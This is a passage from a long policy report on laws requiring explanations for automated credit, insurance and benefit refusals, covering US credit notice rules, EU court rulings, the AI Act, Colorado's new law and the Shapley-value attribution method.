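One patient's letter cannot show whether a model misapplies a criterion to everyone. To look for such errors, CMS could count how often a company refuses a request and then approves it on the same documents. A reversal without new evidence suggests that the first decision was wrong. In its call for applicants, CMS proposed collecting a similar figure, covering refusals that a company reverses after concluding that it should have approved the request the first time. If CMS published that figure for each company and service, doctors would know better how far to trust the reasons given for refusals.

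## Reasons for refusing credit under US law

The rule that requires health insurers to give doctors a "specific reason" starting in 2026 does not define "specific". Lenders have had a much more exact rule since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. A lender that refuses someone credit must disclose its principal reasons, and these must be the factors that actually affected the decision. A lender that uses a trained model must therefore find out which inputs lowered that applicant's score, whereas the benefit agencies in Idaho and Florida could have found their reasons in a spreadsheet or a table of codes.

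### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

ECOA covers credit for businesses as well as individuals. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice, which must give the lender's reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must also send a notice if it closes an account, worsens the terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

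The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the statute through Regulation B, which bars a lender from just writing that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach its passing score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

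The commentary also covers decisions that combine software with human judgement. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons the lender gives must come from the score. If she passes it and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score is neither a pass nor a fail and an employee refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both.

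The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants could guess that their residence was too short, but someone who reads "number of accounts" cannot tell whether she has too many or too few. ECOA also does not require the lender to disclose the passing score or how its model works in general. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

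### Credit reports and the limited reach into insurance

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when someone makes an unfavourable decision based wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The two statutes require different information, but lenders can meet both duties with one form, which the Federal Reserve Board revised to include the applicant's credit score.

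| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the notice | Creditors | Anyone who acts on a consumer report, including insurers, employers and landlords |
| What it explains | The decision | The credit score, if the decision-maker used one |
| Reasons owed | The principal reasons | Up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries |
| Order of the reasons | Not specified | By their effect on the score |

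The key factors listed in an FCRA notice do not satisfy ECOA. Suppose a man's credit score is lower because he recently applied for several credit cards, but the bank refuses him because his income is too small for the loan. The FCRA notice would list the credit inquiries, but he would need the ECOA notice to learn that the bank refused him because of his income.

Unlike ECOA, FCRA gives applicants access to the data. They can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it, and the bureau must investigate. These rights depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused over her rental history. If she supplied the record herself, there may be no consumer report to dispute. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), Colorado will close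 part of this gap in January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them.

ECOA does not apply to insurance decisions. FCRA does, but for insurers it defines an adverse action as one taken in underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. A car insurer that charges a driver more because of her credit report owes her a notice, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that this is true only if she would have paid less had the insurer ignored her credit score. A health plan that refuses to pay for a scan after reading clinical notes is not underwriting and has not used a consumer report, so neither statute applies. A benefits agency may owe an FCRA notice if it refuses someone because of a commercial report on her wages, but not if it relies on its own records.

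### One score, two lawful reasons

To pick the principal reasons from a score, a lender has to compare the applicant with somebody. The official commentary describes two comparisons. A lender can use the average points earned by applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or the average earned by all applicants. In either case it subtracts the applicant's points from the average for each factor:

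shortfallᵢ = averageᵢ − applicant's pointsᵢ

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, a woman's application earns points for three factors, and more points are better:

| | Payment history | Credit use | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 65 | 35 | 50 | 150 |
| Average of those who just passed | 80 | 45 | 52 | 177 |
| **Her shortfall against them** | **15** | 10 | 2 | 27 |
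| Average of all applicants | 75 | 55 | 60 | 190 |
| **Her shortfall against them** | 10 | **20** | 10 | 40 |

A lender that compares her with applicants who just passed will give payment history as the main reason, while another lender using the same formula and file will give credit use if it compares her with all applicants. Both notices are lawful because the CFPB accepts either method, and ECOA protects a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith. The commentary also permits any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one, a loose standard given how much the two methods' results can differ.

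Comparing her with people who just passed is probably more useful if she wants to reapply, because it shows what separates her from the least qualified people who got the loan. But it does not show how much she has to improve. If the passing mark is 175, raising her payment history to 80 points would bring her total to only 165, and raising her credit use to 55 points would bring it to only 170. She needs to improve on both factors, but the lender does not have to tell her so in either notice.

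A lender with only three factors could avoid the problem by listing them all. A modern credit model may have hundreds, so the way the lender groups them also affects which reasons rank highest. Suppose a model has separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each lowers an applicant's score by 6 points, while high credit use lowers it by 10. Credit use ranks first if the lender treats each input separately, but late payment ranks first, with 18 points, if the lender combines the three late-payment inputs. Grouping often makes a notice easier to understand, but a group that is too broad can hide the real reason.

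If a trained model does not assign separate points to each factor, the lender needs a feature attribution method, such as one based on Shapley values. The lender must also choose a comparison group, decide how to group the inputs, and establish that the method describes the model accurately.

### The CFPB's two circulars

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), a lender could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Its "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that used such an explanation had to be able to validate its accuracy, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models.

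The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with notices that were too vague. The agency publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and it told lenders not to tick the closest box if the real reason was something else. It gave examples:

| What the model relied on | Reason that would probably be inadequate |
|---|---|
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" |
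| The kinds of shop a cardholder used or goods she bought | "Purchasing history" |
| References from banks only | "Insufficient credit references" |

The stated reasons need to be accurate because applicants may act on them. A nurse told that her projected income is insufficient might send proof of a pay rise. If the model had lowered her score because she is a nurse, the proof would change nothing, and she would not learn the real reason for the refusal.

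CFPB examiners also raised the subject when they inspected lenders. A law firm writing on LexBlog called one CFPB supervision report the agency's clearest directive yet on how to derive reasons from machine-learning models.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It explained in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting its enforcement to what statutes required, and it thought nobody had relied on the guidance enough to justify keeping it. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the notice did not dispute what any of the documents said.

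The withdrawal did not change the law on notices. The statute itself requires specific reasons, and neither it nor Regulation B has an exception for complex models. The requirements on accuracy and on unexpected factors come from the official commentary, which the CFPB did not withdraw. The withdrawal did remove the agency's explicit warning about post hoc methods and its examples of vague reasons. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, though the commentary would make that difficult if the model had scored the applicant's profession.

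The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the changes, which took effect on 21 July. The agency removed the "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The commentary still requires accurate reasons for each refusal.

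The amendment may still make those reasons less useful. Congress intended the notice partly to deter discrimination, since a lender that must give its reasons may hesitate to use a factor it would be embarrassed to disclose. Suppose an applicant learns that a bank refused her because of where she shops, and she suspects that this factor mostly excludes people of her ethnic group. The regulation now provides that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims, but she can still bring one under the Act. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) therefore advises lenders to keep testing for such effects.

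Critics think other federal bank regulators are also doing too little. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, saying it ignored the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse people without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

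### Who enforces the duty

ECOA lets applicants sue for damages and a court order without waiting for a regulator to act. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), the car maker's finance company refused a man a loan and sent him a form letter that gave "insufficient" credit references as the reason. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found this explanation inadequate, partly because it might make him think that more references would help. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a dealer decided not to send a woman's application to any lender. The Seventh Circuit held that this decision could itself count as a refusal that required a notice.

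In both cases the applicant could see the fault, because Fischl's letter was vague and Treadway received none. It is much harder to sue over a notice that is specific but false. If a lender tells someone that his accounts are too new when the model marked him down for his postcode, he has no reason to doubt it. Even if he does, he needs the lender's records to prove the reason false, much as the Cigna plaintiffs needed records to show that PxDx had handled their claims. The potential award is also small, since ECOA limits punitive damages for one person to $10,000. Most federal courts have held that only public authorities can enforce the FCRA notice duty, so a driver whose insurer fails to send a notice usually cannot sue over it.

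Regulators can investigate a company's internal practices. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued CompuCredit, a credit card company, alleging that it had failed to tell customers that it reduced their credit limits because of where they used their cards, including pawn shops and night clubs. The suit relied on the law against deceptive marketing rather than the duty to give reasons.

State attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance law as well as their own states' laws. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting for unfair effects and had sent refused applicants inaccurate notices. The case shows that states can partly make up for the CFPB's withdrawal,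 but it did not establish how accurate the reasons given for a model's decisions must be.

The duty to give reasons may have had its greatest effect on lenders' choice of models, before they sent any notices. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in restricted forms, because they were unsure whether they could explain it well enough to satisfy regulators. Some lenders constrain a model so that a factor can affect the score in only one direction. For example, an extra late payment can never improve someone's score. None of the benefit agencies or health insurers in the earlier cases is known to have simplified a model because it had to give reasons.

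### Testing explanation tools on refused applicants

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, also tested whether commercial explanation tools can find the reasons for a refusal. They worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research group. Mastercard's charitable centre, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures helped pay for the work. Blattner and Spiess trained four main credit models on real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Two were fairly simple and used 44 inputs, while the other two used 652. The complex models predicted defaults better. Given a randomly chosen person who defaulted and another who repaid, the best complex model would rate the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for a logit model, a conventional statistical formula.

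The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom one of the complex models gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies supplied four reasons for each refusal, and the researchers ran four open-source tools for comparison. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which uses a simpler formula to approximate the model near one applicant.

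Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four factors given as reasons. If the model accepted those applicants, something else must have mattered. In the second, they improved the four factors and recorded how often the model changed its decision. They repeated both tests with four factors chosen at random.

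| How the tool chose four factors | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logit model: similar applicants accepted | Logit model: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful factors first | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower figures are better in the columns for similar applicants, and higher figures are better in those for reversals. On the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly found factors related to the refusal, while LIME did little better than chance. A lender that used LIME on such models could send thousands of notices with specific, plausible but wrong reasons.

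A small choice in the settings also mattered. Two of the SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect regardless of direction, and for them the model accepted up to 24% of similar applicants. A list made this way can include a factor that helped the applicant, such as a long credit history that raised her score, which makes no sense as a reason for refusing her.

When even two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared on average only 1.8 of four factors, compared with 2.4 for the logit model. Much of the disagreement came from closely related inputs, such as two measures of card balances, and grouping the inputs by type raised the overlap on the complex models to about 2.3. Disagreement over related inputs is less serious than naming unrelated reasons, but the choice of vendor, like the choice of comparison group, can still change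 the reasons given in the notice.

The results support a position between the CFPB's doubts in 2022 and the vendors' confidence. Some post hoc methods do identify relevant factors in complex models, so a lender need not give up such models to comply. But it has to test the method on its own model, because a poor method produces output that looks just as convincing. The tests did not cover the last step, in which a lender turns a technical input into a sentence for the applicant. The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide many input names, so they could not check whether the final wording was accurate.

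Zest AI (2025), one of the companies in the Stanford tests, has since reported its own experiment that it says confirms its method gives accurate reasons. It distinguishes this method from "problematic" post hoc ones and argues that lenders need not limit themselves to simple models. This is weaker evidence because the company sells the product it tested. The Stanford results cannot confirm the company's claim, because the researchers concealed which company produced which answers.

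### Whether a notice helps someone get credit

Congress wanted the notice to educate applicants as well as protect them, so that they could improve their finances or correct a mistake. To test the first aim, Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year.

The proposed changes worked for 80% of applicants on average under the logit model, and for 36% and 27% under the complex models. The most successful tool got 98% of applicants past one of the complex models, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. Many proposals were also unrealistic because they were larger than any one-year change in the researchers' data. The researchers drew the 3,000 applicants from everyone the model would refuse, however bad their scores, so people who narrowly missed the threshold would probably have had easier options.

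An accurate reason is also different from useful advice. For about 35% of applicants, none of the factors a tool gave as reasons were among those it suggested changing. If a default from three years ago was the main reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it, although the applicant can do nothing about it except wait. When a complex model gives a little weight to each of several hundred inputs, there may be no short list of changes that would reverse the decision.

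Notices are more promising as a way to correct mistakes, since a person can check a fact in her credit file without understanding the model. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help. About a quarter found a potentially important error, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute got at least one change to their report. Roughly one participant in twenty ended up in a better risk category. So disputes can work, but the participants had help that refused applicants seldom get, and they were not responding to an adverse action notice. A lender could measure the effect of notices by randomly varying how much detail they contain and counting how many people dispute their reports or later get a loan.

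### A similar rule for claims

The credit rule's accuracy requirement would be its most valuable part for insurance and benefit claims. The health insurance rules already require specific reasons, but they do not say clearly what must happen when software and a clinician both take part in a decision. Under the model offered by the commentary on mixed credit decisions, if UnitedHealth's forecast had actually determined when a patient's coverage ended, the insurer would have to give "predicted length of stay" as a reason and could not rely only on a medical explanation written to fit the date. If a doctor had really made the decision after examining the patient's records, the reasons would be the facts the doctor considered.

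On its own, however, the credit rule would be a poor replacement for what patients already have. Giving "mobility" as a reason would satisfy the rule, but a patient needs to know whether the plan administrator believes she can now walk unaided and which coverage criterion that affects. The ERISA regulation gives members of employer plans more of this information, along with an appeal. The difference makes sense because a patient or benefit claimant, unlike a borrower, is entitled to payment if she meets a standard, and she needs to know the standard to argue that she meets it.

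A lender may lawfully refuse someone because a model predicts that she will default, so it can usually give its true reason without admitting that it broke the law. But a Medicare Advantage plan may not end care on the basis of a forecast alone, so a plan that truthfully gave a forecast as its only reason would be admitting a violation. Some insurers might avoid this admission by making sure that a clinician really decides, and others by leaving the forecast out of the letter. A regulator could tell the difference only by comparing the letters with records of what the software recommended and what the clinician read.

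## General rights to an explanation in Europe and Colorado

US duties to give reasons apply to particular sectors, such as lending or health insurance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers automated decisions in every sector, so the same provisions protect someone refused a loan, a disability benefit or an insurance payment. A similarly broad Colorado law takes effect in January 2027, but it exempts health insurers. Both laws require more when software plays a larger part in the decision, which gives deployers a reason to involve an employee before refusing someone.

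### What the GDPR promises

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A deployer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Benefit agencies are most likely to rely on a law that authorises the automation. That law must provide the safeguards, so they may differ between countries. Health insurers may also base an automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

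Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Only recital 71, which is in the regulation's preamble rather than its articles, mentions an explanation of the particular decision, so a company could argue that it owed the person just a general description of its system. Two judgments about credit scores from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), have since answered much of this question.

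### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payments. After a lender refused a man credit because of his score, he asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to delete data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. In the National Law Review's summary, SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

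The CJEU rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

SCHUFA's argument would have left applicants with no one obliged to explain their score. The bank could have said that its employee made the decision, and it might not have known how SCHUFA produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed no explanation. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

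The test has no threshold. A bank that follows low scores 98% of the time presumably draws strongly on them, but the answer is less clear at 70%. An applicant cannot see how the bank treated other applicants, so she may need its records to prove that Article 22 applies to her. The CJEU sent the man's case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring, according to Michalsons, a law firm.

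### A refused phone contract

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

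According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave her only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". The information even suggested that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR.

That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

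- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company assigned her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over a 12-month period, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The description must be concise and in plain language, even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or an account of every step does not comply, because neither is short and clear enough. The court reasoned that people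 need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, which is also why the Idaho judges required reasons in the first letter.

### Showing what would have changed the result

The court suggested one form of explanation that might be enough for a credit profile. The company could tell the person how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". This is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CK scored 52, the pass mark was 60, and each year at the same address added 4 points:

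(60 − 52) ÷ 4 = 2 more years

A letter could then tell her that she would have passed with two more years at her address. She could check whether the company had recorded her move correctly. She would also learn how far she fell short, which a US reason code does not show.

But several changes might each have reversed the refusal. If being ten years older would also have added 8 points, a company might prefer to mention the address, since mentioning age could prompt an age discrimination complaint. The CJEU did not specify which change to report. It allowed counterfactual explanations without requiring them, and left the Vienna court to decide whether they are sufficient.

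A court can test such a statement without publishing the formula. An expert could run the company's software on CK's data with two years added and see whether she passed. That would partly address the Vienna court's worry that a company could send false information without anyone knowing.

### Trade secrets and a five-year wait

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

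Unlike the remedy proposed in the Houston teachers' case, the European approach lets the company keep using its score, and someone independent can examine how it is calculated. But the person first has to file a complaint or lawsuit, and few people would do that over a €10 phone contract.

CK's case shows that a right to an explanation may do little for applicants if it isn't enforced. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court's final decision, she was still trying to get that decision enforced. The CJEU had suspended her case for about 14 months because of the SCHUFA case. Both judgments may help future applicants more than the two people who brought the cases. They leave open how Article 15(1)(h) applies to a refused benefit or insurance claim, where the reason may be a medical judgement or a disputed fact rather than a score.

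### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if the decision is not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

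The Act's list of high-risk uses determines who benefits:

| Field | Systems on the list | Whether the right reaches a refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them | Yes |
| Credit | Those that assess creditworthiness or set credit scores, except to detect financial fraud | Yes, for a refused loan |
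| Insurance | Those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Probably not, if the insurer has already sold the policy and refuses to pay for treatment |

A European insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to end payment for nursing care could therefore argue that Article 86 did not apply, because forecasting a length of stay is neither pricing a policy nor assessing whom to insure. A patient could reply that "risk assessment" is broad enough to include such a forecast, but the wording ties the term to pricing. If a public health service used the same tool, the benefits category would probably cover it. The list does not include home or car insurance.

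The EU AI Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Robodebt's averaging of income would probably fall outside Article 86 for that reason, even though the Act's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming benefits. Article 86 gives no right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

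The right to an explanation under Article 86 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for the listed high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the right will probably not start until those rules do.

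### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. The legislature later delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the general duty of care and annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

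The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about lending, insurance, public benefits and several other fields. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also explain how she can:

1. find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used;
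2. request her personal data and correct factual errors in it;
3. get a "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable".

She cannot demand correction of a prediction or score, only of the facts that went into it.

The definition of human review is stricter than in most of the state insurance laws. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. This would rule out a doctor who saw only the two codes that PxDx had compared.

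Yet the law would not help Cigna's members. It covers insurance decisions, including "claims adjudication", but exempts organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, from nearly all its duties except in employment decisions. HIPAA covers health insurers and Medicaid programmes, so the law probably would not help in a case like Idaho's either. Other insurers count as complying if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute against unfair discrimination by algorithms. The state insurance commissioner may write rules on what those insurers must tell customers, but does not have to.

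Lenders and agencies that pay non-medical benefits have no such general exemption. But the law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state agency might argue that it does not do business.

### How specific Colorado's reasons must be

The statute requires a description of the technology's role but does not expressly require reasons for the decision. The attorney general's office tried to add that requirement in draft rules published in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required deployers to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. Deployers would also have had to disclose any score that was a principal reason, along with the data behind it, and to identify any missing information, which is what Indiana's welfare applicants needed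 to know.

A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have broken the rule. The law firm Fisher Phillips, writing about hiring, concluded that employers could not use a tool whose vendor was unable to supply reasons for individual results. The same logic would apply to a lender or a benefit agency, and it resembles the position the CFPB took on complex credit models and withdrew in 2025. But the statute lets a developer withhold trade secrets from the deployer, so an agency might buy a system and only then discover that it cannot write a lawful notice.

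Some of the draft's examples set a low standard. It accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, although a person with several illnesses could not tell which one counted against her. In another example, software refuses a home insurance claim because the owner has claimed before and is predicted, based on location, to claim again. The sample letter states these reasons clearly, but an owner with a damaged roof needs to know whether the policy covers the damage. The draft warned that using a reason in an example did not mean the reason was lawful.

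The review rules were also uneven. If a tenant was refused a new lease over violations her landlord had already cleared her of, a reviewer would look at her evidence. A shopper refused a store card would get only a check that the software had worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit. That check would not correct a badly chosen limit, and it seems hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

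The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, told the office that the rules still went beyond the statute. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that deployers would have to name every data source and disclose final scores, which might let people work out how a model operates. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

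Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it thinks a fix is possible and the violation was not knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so few staff, the office will probably concentrate on patterns of violations, and a person who receives a single inadequate denial letter may get no help.

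### Adding a nominal reviewer

The GDPR's protections against automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A deployer might therefore have an employee approve whatever the software recommends, as former employees say Cigna's doctors did, and then claim that a human made the decision. If that worked, the person would lose her rights under Article 22 and her right to information about the decision's logic under Article 15(1)(h). She would keep only the right to see and correct her data.

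SCHUFA makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by involving a person, because the court applied the article even though people at the bank took part in the decision. European data protection authorities had also advised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. But the score in SCHUFA came from a company separate from the bank, so an insurer that builds its own model could argue that its reviewer makes the only decision. A court would probably still ask whether the reviewer simply followed the model's output, though the court in SCHUFA did not have to settle that question.

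Suppose instead that a benefits officer reads the whole file but gives a fraud score considerable weight. The decision is no longer solely automated, so the agency may not have to explain the score's logic, even though the score may have changed the outcome. Other laws set different thresholds for human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027 and are a useful comparison, although they do not cover insurance or public benefits.

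| Law | What the software must do | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make the decision alone, or produce a score on which someone else draws strongly | Genuine review can end the right; routine approval probably does not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Produce output on which the deployer bases its decision | The right can still apply |
| Colorado | Materially influence the decision | The right still applies if the output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor |
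| California | Substantially replace human decision-making | The rules do not apply if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |

Colorado's approach covers the benefits officer, but someone has to establish whether the score influenced the officer. The October draft would presume influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut this with evidence, for example that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. If a careful reviewer finds that someone earns too much for a benefit and an accurate model gives the same result, their agreement does not show that the model influenced the reviewer.

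The objection is right about what agreement can prove, but the presumption has a practical justification, because the deployer holds the evidence and the claimant does not. A deployer could also measure the influence directly. It could take claims that the software recommends refusing and hide the recommendation from reviewers in a random half of them:

influence = refusal rate with the recommendation shown − refusal rate with it hidden

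If reviewers refuse 90% of claims in both halves, the recommendation made little difference on average. If they refuse 90% when they see the recommendation and 60% when they do not, it changed the result for about 30 in every 100 people.

The comparison would miss the influence of software that selects claims for staff to review, as PxDx does. Colorado's statute excludes "administrative routing" that does not materially influence a denial, and deployers will probably argue that selecting claims falls under this exclusion.

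## What explanation methods can and cannot supply

The laws on automated denials set out what a person must learn or be able to do, but they seldom name a technique. A deployer has to turn each duty into something that its records or software can produce:

| Technical requirement | Where it has come up | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the inputs used | Florida's missing income figures | The record as it stood on the day of the decision |
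| Name the factors that mattered in this case | US credit notices | A way to rank the inputs by their effect |
| State what would change the result | The EU court's suggestion for credit scores | The ability to run the model on altered inputs |
| Show that the stated reason was the operative one | The dispute over nH Predict | Evidence that the outcome depended on that reason |
| Let a reviewer rerun the decision | The Houston teachers' scores | The saved inputs, the same version of the model and the written criteria |

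Naming the inputs and rerunning the decision mostly require good record-keeping. The other three requirements are harder to meet when a trained model is too complex to work through by hand, because the deployer then needs a separate, post hoc method to explain the output.

### One refusal, several correct explanations

Suppose an insurer's software adds penalty points to home insurance claims and refuses any claim with 20 points or more. A woman's claim gets 52 points: 30 because it has no repair invoice (A), 12 because her address does not match the policy (B) and 10 because it has no photographs (C).

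The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and v(S) is the output when only the factors in the set S count. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

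If v is the score, the order makes no difference, because each factor always adds the same number of points. A gets 58% of the total, B gets 23% and C gets 19%. But the woman wants to know about the refusal, not the score. If v is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the method credits whichever factor takes the total to 20:

| Order | Running total | Factor that causes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
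| A, B, C | 30, 42, 52 | A |
| A, C, B | 30, 40, 52 | A |
| B, A, C | 12, 42, 52 | A |
| B, C, A | 12, 22, 52 | C |
| C, A, B | 10, 40, 52 | A |
| C, B, A | 10, 22, 52 | B |

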